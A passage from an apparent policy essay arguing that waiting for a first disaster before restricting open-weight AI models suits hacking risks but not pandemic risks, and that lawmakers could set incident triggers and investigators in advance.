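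With one attempt every two years and a one-year period, the chance is 61 per cent. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. With two attempts a year, the chance would fall to 14 per cent, which is still high when the next attack could kill millions.

A warning might also come too late. If an attacker needed a year to prepare, developers could publish a year's worth of better models in the meantime, and a later ban would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Investigators might not learn that an open model had helped.

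Governments also might not react as strongly as he expects. He cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of politicians responding once something has gone wrong. The attack led to investigations and new bills, but by the start of December, more than four months later, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

Waiting is therefore a reasonable policy for hacking, where attacks are frequent and people can repair much of the damage, but a poor one for pandemics. In both cases, it would be safer for lawmakers to decide in advance which kinds of incident would trigger which restrictions, and who would investigate whether an open model had played a part.
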